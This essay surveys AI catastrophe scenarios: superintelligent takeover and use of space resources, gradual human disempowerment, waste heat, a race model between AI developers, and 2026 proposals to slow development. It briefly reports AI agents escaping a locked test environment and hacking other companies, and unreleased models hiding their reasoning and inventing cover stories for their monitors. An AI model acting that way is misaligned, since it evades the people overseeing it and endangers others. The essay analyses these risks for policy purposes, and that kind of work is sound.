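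A single superintelligence might still use all the resources in space for something worthless. Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine uses up no resources in a race, but it leaves nothing that anyone else would want, whereas the rivals in Wei Dai's game keep most of their galaxies for whatever they value.

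A machine with modest goals might use only a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely to last, because a company whose AI withdrew to live quietly would consider it a failure and build another. He also argued that an AI with many goals probably has at least one with no upper limit, which more energy would always help it pursue further. Even an AI that wanted to avoid effort might build another AI to do the work for it. These arguments make it likely that some AI would want the resources of other stars, but they don't show that the first AI to take control would want them.

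Such an AI might use the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and a superintelligence could use that mass to build computers. If it took the Sun apart, leaving a gap in its mirrors would no longer keep the Earth lit. To keep people alive, it would have to light the Earth artificially or move them somewhere else. A superintelligence that cared about people could still do this easily, but it would take more effort than leaving a gap.

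If the superintelligence cared slightly about people, humans might survive on Earth, or in a shelter, while the machine used everything else. Greenblatt expects the future to be much worse in that case, even though nobody would have to die. On a person-affecting view, this would be much less bad than everyone being killed, although the people alive would have lost control of their future. By Bostrom's count of possible lives, almost everything would be lost, since humans would have only one planet while the machine used several billion trillion stars. The loss would be smaller if the machine's goals had some value of their own. For example, it might fill the galaxies with minds that enjoy their lives, though not for our sake.

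Several AIs with different goals might seize power together. If they could not agree to share what lay beyond the solar system, they would be in the same position as Hanson's settlers. Each would have to weigh sparing the Earth against the head start the others would gain with every month it spent doing so.

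## Gradual replacement and an overheated Earth

People could also lose control of their future without any AI seizing it from them. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that small improvements in AI could cause this, because each one gives companies and governments a reason to hand a little more work to AI. They thought this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, and that it could end in human extinction.

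The argument starts from why large institutions serve people at all. Companies need workers and paying customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike or desert. A song or a belief survives only if people like it enough to pass it on. Elections and laws matter too, but they are easier to defend when the powerful can't manage without the public. Each time a machine takes over something that only people could do, some institution needs people a little less.

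### How one loss leads to another

People begin to lose influence over the economy when their wages fall. Cheap copies of AI workers can push wages down towards the cost of the hardware that runs them, and people with less to spend have less say over what gets made. If companies come to do most of their business with one another, a new power station is more likely to supply a chip factory than to heat homes.

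Governments also depend on people's wages. Taxes on income and payrolls bring in more than four fifths of the American federal government's revenue. If AI companies paid most of that revenue instead, and machines replaced police and soldiers, the government would have little to fear from a general strike. Culture changes too, because AI can supply most of what people read and watch, and may in time make up most of the audience. Ideas could then spread whether or not they benefited people.

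Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose that AI companies pay most of a country's taxes, and a town objects to one company's new data centre. Ministers lose more by offending the company than by offending the town. The company can afford more lobbyists, and the residents get much of their news from AI systems. If the government blocks the data centre anyway, a neighbouring country may take it, along with the revenue and any military advantage. The town loses some power with each dispute, even though nobody involved wants people to lose power.

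This could begin well before AIs can work alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, human workers will probably compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could increasingly reflect those values less, even while people still have jobs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence and of any realistic means of restoring it. Disempowered people could still be numerous and prosperous, so extinction would require a further step.

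### Extinction without an enemy

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people need substantial resources to live well, and that a civilization which no longer answered to them might not leave them enough. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, had already described how competition between companies could do this. He imagined superintelligent machines that serve the market perfectly, under governments that interfere with it as little as possible. In his account, a company grows mainly by reinvesting what it keeps:

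retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes

Companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition pushes down what they pay out. Pueyo expected payments to owners to fall, as wages would. Suppose two automated companies start out equal and each earns 20 per cent a year on its capital. One pays half its earnings to shareholders and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other belongs to a foundation with no human beneficiaries and reinvests everything. After 50 years, the second company is about 78 times as large as the first.

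Pueyo compared human shareholders in such an economy to parasites, which usually persist by breeding fast enough to make up for heavy losses. But owners who spent little would do much better than this comparison suggests. A company that paid out 1 per cent of its earnings would be 8 per cent smaller than the foundation's after 50 years, and if the company were vast, that 1 per cent would be plenty to live on. The people in danger are those who own little or spend most of what they earn.

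Bostrom argued that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share of the wealth would be a fortune. Pueyo answered that this depends on the price of essentials. Machines can make most goods cheaper, but food needs land, which the machines may also need.

The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. Planted with wheat, that area yields grain worth roughly $150 a year. Under solar panels that convert a fifth of the light, it would generate about 72 kilowatts on average. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth some $32,000 a year, before the cost of the panels. Few farmers switch today because nobody wants that much electricity. An industry that could always use more electricity would bid up the price of land, and with it the price of bread, until people who couldn't match its offers went hungry, even if every sale were legal.

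### Whether people would correct course

Humans initially own the machines, can tax them through elected governments, and could ask obedient AIs for advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, guesses that a catastrophe of this kind is about ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or by an extreme concentration of power. It suggests that people could respond to problems as they emerged, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

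Ownership gives people less control than it seems to. Most people with money in an index fund don't know what its companies did last week. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has compared human owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, so they are a better precedent for losing influence than for dying out.

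Tax revenue could replace lost wages if governments still wanted to help. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, a small piece of text that a model processes, and argues that governments must pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It compares such governments to states that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens there live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are fairly comfortable but cannot vote their rulers out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to act early.

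Honest AI advisers might help most, because they could warn people that a policy would leave them powerless. In online discussions of the paper, critics expected people to ask for such warnings and heed them. A co-author replied that companies and government bodies will run most AIs, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. Good advice also can't solve a coordination problem. If ten countries each learn that slowing down alone would leave them defenceless, all ten may carry on.

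These objections are stronger against extinction than against disempowerment. Voters would notice rising food prices long before they starved, and a large majority could probably protect farmland if elections still worked. But people could lose their influence while they were still comfortable, and they might not find out until they needed it. The process could also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war or a long shortage of chips could give people decades to adjust.

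### The share of income that goes to workers

American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That put 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 with a share below half. Kulveit and colleagues predict a fall like this as the first step in their argument.

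However, workers' share of gross income had been drifting down for decades before companies could buy AI that did office work. The share also leaves out what self-employed people earn. Gross income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment, and the chips in data centres need replacing quickly, so a building boom can reduce workers' share without reducing anybody's pay. If machines were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), reported growth over the year at the low end of its range for the past two years.

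Even if AI caused a clear fall in labour's share of income, that would not test the political part of the argument. The other half of income still goes to people or to companies that people own, and national accounts don't measure whether governments listen to people.

### How fast industry could grow

Disempowerment could happen even if the economy grows slowly, but rapid growth adds a physical danger. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots take over both the supervision and the manual labor that humans now provide. The supply of workers would no longer limit industrial growth, so output could double every few years or even months.

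Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots do all the work, an economy can make every input it needs, including its workforce. Binder used the tables to calculate how fast such an economy could copy itself if it reinvested everything. He found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

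Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An automated economy could give half of its output to people and still double every 20 months. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth would be slower at first, since few such robots exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two years to double again.

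This calculation estimates what full automation would make possible but gives little evidence of how likely full automation is. As *AI industrial takeoff part 1* notes, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output now doubles about every three years. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That is still about 30 times current production, so the shortage would probably delay rapid growth for only a few years.

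### How much heat the Earth can lose

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If industry releases more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away. This happens even if no one burns fossil fuel.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The Earth absorbs 2.2 million times as much power from sunlight, so data centres' use would have to double 21 times to match it. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about double in five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). At that pace, 21 doublings would take about a century, but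 at one doubling a year they would take 21 years.

The climate would change well before that. Waste heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2.4 watts for each of the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and probably warms the planet by about 3 degrees, so 2.4 watts should warm it by roughly 2 degrees.

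| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Watts per square metre | Doublings of data-centre use | Doublings of all human energy use | Warming from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 14 | 6 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 24 | 18 | 9 | 7°C |
| 100% | 240 | 21 | 13 | 55°C |

The last column assumes that temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the heat that the Earth must radiate. Doubling the heat multiplies the temperature by 1.19, from 288 kelvin to 343. The formula ignores feedbacks, so it gives too little warming, such as 0.7 degrees in the first row instead of 2. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

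Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, used the same formula to estimate when growth would boil the oceans. The economist Wim Naudé assumed that a superintelligence would raise economic growth to 35 per cent a year, and got an answer of about 26 years. His assumption that energy use grows nine tenths as fast as the economy actually gives 30, because he divided by the wrong growth rate at the last step. The difference hardly matters to people, who would be dead long before the oceans boiled. Naudé notes that about six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C is fatal. (This is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth shows, and at 35°C sweating no longer cools the body.)

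Total human energy use is six doublings away from the 1 per cent mark. If it followed the path that Binder projects for electricity, the first two doublings would take six years. The other four would take another four to eight years, depending on how much the economy relied on solar and nuclear power. Energy use could therefore reach the mark within 10 to 14 years of full automation. If it grew by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 420 years. Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* reports a model by Balbi and Lingam in which growth at that rate makes a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

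The oceans would delay the warming at first. Even if none of the heat escaped, 2.4 watts per square metre would take more than five years to warm the top 100 metres of water by one degree, though a hundred times as much heat would take only three weeks.

### Why growth might stop sooner

The data-centre example illustrates the arithmetic of repeated doubling and is not a forecast. Six more doublings would raise data centres' electricity use to about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what the whole world now generates. The International Energy Agency finds that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment are already limiting the growth of data centres. Computers could also become far more energy-efficient. Pueyo accepted that an economy might keep growing through online services without using more energy, but warned that greater efficiency can make an activity so cheap that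 total use rises.

The amount of heating also depends on the source of the energy. Fusion, fission and power beamed down from space all add new heat, while solar panels on the ground mostly use light that the ground would have absorbed anyway. But supplying 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts with panels that convert a fifth of the light would take about 32 million square kilometres, an area larger than Africa. A solar-powered industry would therefore compete with farms for land before it overheated the planet.

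People could cancel some of the heat by reflecting sunlight. Reflecting 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs would offset the heat in the first row of the table. Offsetting the heat in the last row would mean blocking all of that sunlight, which would kill every plant that grows outdoors.

Industry could also move into space. 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes waste heat as the hardest of the Earth's physical limits to engineer around, and as a reason for such a move. There is little need to keep computer chips on Earth, and sunlight and minerals are more plentiful elsewhere. Forethought estimates that solar farms in space could collect over a billion times as much energy as panels on Earth could. The factories and computers would have to move as well as the power stations, because energy sent back to Earth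 would still end up as heat here.

Whether they left in time would depend on who bore the harm from the warming. A country that builds another fusion plant gets all of its power but shares its heat with the whole world, so the atmosphere's capacity to lose heat is a commons, like the halibut off Alaska. Forethought warns that authoritarian countries might grow faster by ignoring environmental rules, and Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. *How fast is post AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with Binder, covers why competition makes restraint unstable and why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. Hanson's settlers neglect their oases for much the same reason.

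Machines would also have less reason than people to stop. Many chips run at 70 or 80°C, so a machine economy could keep working in a climate too hot for people to survive outdoors, although hotter air would make cooling harder. If waste heat doubled every year, it would rise from 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight to 10 per cent in little more than three years, less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

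Pueyo's remedy was degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy that serves people's needs instead of expanding. He hoped that the rich would support it once they saw that machines could replace owners and managers too. That gives them a motive to agree, but a country that shrank its economy alone would fall behind armed rivals within a few years. An enforceable limit on waste heat would be a smaller demand, and satellites can already measure the heat the Earth absorbs and emits. Companies could still expand beyond the Earth, where the limit would not apply.

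## A race between AI developers and proposals to slow it

AI development is uncontrolled only if nobody is both able and willing to stop or steer it. In 2026 the American government showed that it could hold AI back for a while. According to Fortune (2026), export controls kept two Anthropic models offline for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Company leaders also became more willing to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September. But the government's measures limited who could use the models and did not stop the companies from training better ones, and no new law had passed by early December.

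Each developer has a reason to take risks that all of them would rather avoid, because whoever is first keeps the gain while everyone bears the risk. Suppose a shortcut would earn a company with 5,000 employees an extra $10 billion but add a one in ten thousand chance of killing everyone on Earth. The company would keep all of the money, but its own staff would account for only half a death out of the 800,000 expected deaths.

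### Comparison with the nuclear race

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed the claim that competition between countries would make rules on AI fail, as some people thought it had made nuclear controls fail. In a later summary for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Shulman and Armstrong described three ways in which a race to build advanced AI could differ from the race to build nuclear weapons.

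A small lead could matter much more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, and the United States could not easily disarm the Soviet Union during its four years as the only one. If AI made research fifty times as fast, a country with a six-month lead could make 25 years of progress before its rival reached the point where the leader had started. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap like this might allow the leader to disarm even rivals with nuclear weapons.

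Developing AI could itself also be dangerous. The Manhattan Project's scientists worried that a test might set fire to the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether governments would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk to everyone. Shulman and Armstrong expected the countries least worried about the danger to be more likely to take the lead, a selection effect like the one at Hanson's frontier.

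Finally, an agreement would be harder to verify. A bomb needs rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch both very closely. Other countries can punish a state they catch with secret bombs, but one that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish.

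The point about equipment is weaker today, because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres. Inspectors can find these easily enough, but they can't tell from outside whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far competing teams would sacrifice safety for speed. Each of n teams has the following:

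- c is its capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- s is the level of safety it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is its enmity towards the others, also from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, where c is a team's skill and s is its level of safety. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, so at e = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the most skilled team will probably win anyway, so the others gain little by taking risks.

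Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and scores 0.5 on average. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its average score to about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, and if both cut to 0.9, each still wins half the time but scores only 0.45 on average.

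They stop cutting when the gain from a further small cut, ε, equals its cost. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, so the gain is seε/µ. The cost is ε/2, because the extra risk matters only in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. The two are equal when s = µ/2e, or 0.5 in this example. For n teams, the result is

s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

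as long as µ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. In the example, the two teams end up with an even chance of disaster and an average score of 0.25 each. They have halved their own prospects, and neither is any more likely to win than at the start.

### What teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take the biggest risks. A team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is

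1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is less than en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. Suppose that the lead is 0.2 and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30 per cent chance of success to none. The leader has to go down to 0.2 to remove the temptation. In general it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, and the chance of disaster is

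1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is less than e

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise

The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases.

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.1, µ = 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
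| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger µ. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 8 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 1.6 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is likely to be so capable that it doesn't need to skimp on safety.

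In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was less odd than it sounds, because AI researchers in 2013 had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Once teams know their own capabilities, whether it is safer to share that information depends on how hostile they are to each other. For bitter rivals in a race where skill matters, the risk is 8 per cent if they keep quiet and 23 per cent if they share. For rivals who almost trust each other, it is 10 per cent if they share and 39 per cent if they don't, because a capable team that can't see the others' capabilities has to worry that if it slows down, a weaker and more reckless team will win.

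### Assumptions that matter most

Nobody has measured µ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the results depends on the assumption that safety always slows a team down. One reader pointed out in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, that developers have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work well in the real world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that the other companies then take much more interest in those practices. Safety that attracts staff and customers would raise a team's score instead of lowering it. This is less likely to work for precautions that outsiders never see, such as checks during training.

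The model also assumes that any developer can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If the highest safety level anyone can reach today is 0.7, an agreement to take every known precaution would still leave a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Going slower would help only if researchers used the time to raise that limit.

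The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also doubtful, because a careless developer in third place may still be dangerous. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, although no developer had won the race.

Enmity may be the assumption that matters most. A company's executives would be unlikely to have an enmity (e) close to 1, since they would die in the disaster too but could live comfortably after losing to a competitor. Governments might be closer to 1 if they expected a rival's victory to bring permanent dictatorship, which Shulman and Armstrong considered possible.

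### The letter and the five principles

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither were. In the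 terms of the model, the signatories asked for a way to make an agreement that the teams could trust each other to keep, rather than for a change in n, e or µ.

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes them.

| Principle | What it would change in the model | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use | Teams would have to find out their own s | Auditors compare the assessment with the company's records |
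| Outside testing, with power to block training or release | There would be a minimum s | Government or licensed testers run the tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Rivals could trust each other's s | Evaluators have an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do |
| A waiting period before a much better model helps to build the next | µ would rise, because cutting corners would gain less | Inspectors read logs of which model each research job used |
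| Capability thresholds | The minimum s would rise as models improved | Testers measure both capability and safety at each step |

The model shows why a selfish company might sincerely want such a law. If the two teams in the first example had to keep their safety at 0.9 or above, both would choose 0.9. The chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and each team's average score would rise from 0.25 to 0.45.

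David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small companies can't, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). In October he had objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

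Sacks had a point about that threshold, because many start-ups could afford to reach it. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 7 million hours to do 10²⁵ of them, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. The November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which addresses much of the objection if the law defines the frontier well. Fewer competitors would make the race safer in most versions of the model, but burdening a start-up that is years behind would do little for safety, because it isn't really in the race.

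Embedded evaluators need to see how capable a company's models are, but under the race model, publishing this information could make bitter rivals less careful. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed is an example of such information. Evaluators could tell competitors whether a company had followed the safety rules and tell only the government how far ahead it was, but the public would then have less warning.

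### Fourteen days

Amodei wants an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November until at least January, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

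In the scathing *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay that point by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought could greatly reduce the danger.

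Even these figures overstate the delay, as Häggström acknowledged, because Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model would have doubled the speed of their work, a 14-day wait sets them back by only seven days. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because Anthropic still lets the new model do safety and security work during the wait, and a better way of monitoring models may also improve how they are trained.

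Keeping new models from the public would do even less to slow the race, because a company could still use an unreleased model to help design the next one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Models that deceive their monitors also make outside testing less reliable, so a law could require a minimum s without anyone knowing whether a company had reached it.

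### Slowing down alone

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The usual objection is that other companies would carry on and the danger would remain.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all the teams choose their safety levels at the same time, but its rules also allow one to go first. Suppose one of the two teams in the first example publicly commits to complete safety and its rival believes it. The rival no longer has to sacrifice as much safety to stay ahead, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its average score rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its AI always works when it wins.

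This argument for acting alone is stronger than most people in the industry seem to think, but it works only if the rival can rely on the commitment. A company that calls its waiting period an experiment gives its competitors little reason to relax. In the model, if one of three equal teams stops completely, the chance of disaster falls from 67 per cent to 50. But the model's teams differ only in capability, and in reality the company most likely to stop may be the one that was taking the most care.

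### Agreement between countries

A law in one country can't bind another country's developers. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If only the American companies waited 60 to 90 days with each generation of models, and each wait delayed them by its full length, they would lose their lead after two to six generations.

Amodei therefore wants to limit China's access to advanced chips while negotiating with it on safety. In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. Export controls could increase the lead, but they might also increase the enmity. If they doubled both, the leader would be no safer.

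Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might reduce enmity without revealing much about either side's capabilities, but it places no limits on either side. In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, which makes it difficult to check.

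The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough, and proposes that the United Nations help design inspections that would work even between countries that distrust each other. Arms control offers some experience with such inspections. Inspectors could start by counting chips and measuring the electricity that data centres use, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

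Some proposals would go further than slowing the race. Alaga and Schuett suggested in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. If all of them paused together, none would fall behind by honestly reporting a failure, but each would have a reason to set itself easy tests. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. A ban that held would remove the reason to race, since no one could build superintelligence. It would also need the most thorough inspections, because a single cheat could gain all the advantages that the others had given up.

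### The case against slowing

Delaying AI would lead to more deaths if AI would save lives. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of one that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. That would be a terrible loss, but it is about the same as the expected deaths from a 0.4 per cent chance of human extinction, counting only people alive today. Anyone who thinks that a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points should accept the delay, even on a person-affecting view.

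The time gained by a slowdown might also achieve nothing. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one would behave. He is more hopeful now because there are models to learn from. But if good safety research needs still more capable models, a slowdown would delay the research along with the danger.

Slowing AI also concentrates power. An agency that can block training decides who may build the most valuable technology, and a government could use that authority against its critics or to favour its friends. If companies kept their best models to themselves, only a few thousand employees could use or examine them. A race spreads power more widely while it lasts, though the winner in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario would end up with all of it.

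These objections are stronger against a long halt than against minimum standards that bind every serious competitor. Amodei himself opposes a general pause. A law may still take some time. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. However, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI.

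## Rules for claiming resources in space

Settlers can use up the shared resources of space in this way only if nobody enforces claims to them. The main law on such claims is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, "or by any other means". Article I lets every country explore and use space freely. These rules are much like those for the high seas, where anyone can fish in water that nobody can own.

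The Space Review points out that the treaty dates from a time when only states went to space. It covers companies mainly through Article VI, which makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. The treaty does not settle whether a company may keep what it digs up. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract, which the Stimson Center describes as a right to resources "throughout the cosmos", and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, also treat extraction as compatible with Article II. The accords let operators announce temporary "safety zones" where others should not interfere. More than 60 countries have now signed them, but China and Russia have not. The Moon Agreement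 of 1979 would have made the resources of the solar system a common heritage, but no country that has landed a craft on the Moon has ratified it.

These rules may soon matter on the Moon. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) puts the next American landing in 2027 or 2028. Most of the Moon's water is near its poles, so a few safety zones could determine who gets it.

### Asteroids, stars and machines that copy themselves

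The American law separates owning a place from owning what is extracted from it. That distinction works for an ordinary mine, but not for machines that can build copies of themselves. The asteroid Bennu weighs about 73 million tonnes. If a company landed a 100-tonne factory there and the factory doubled in mass every year, it would use up the whole asteroid in 20 years. The company could do this without ever claiming to own Bennu, and its safety zone would count as temporary even though it lasted until the asteroid was gone.

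The Sun's legal status is just as unclear. Everyone may use sunlight, but no court has decided whether a company that collected nearly all of it would be appropriating the Sun "by means of use". The American law covers resources such as water and minerals but does not mention light.

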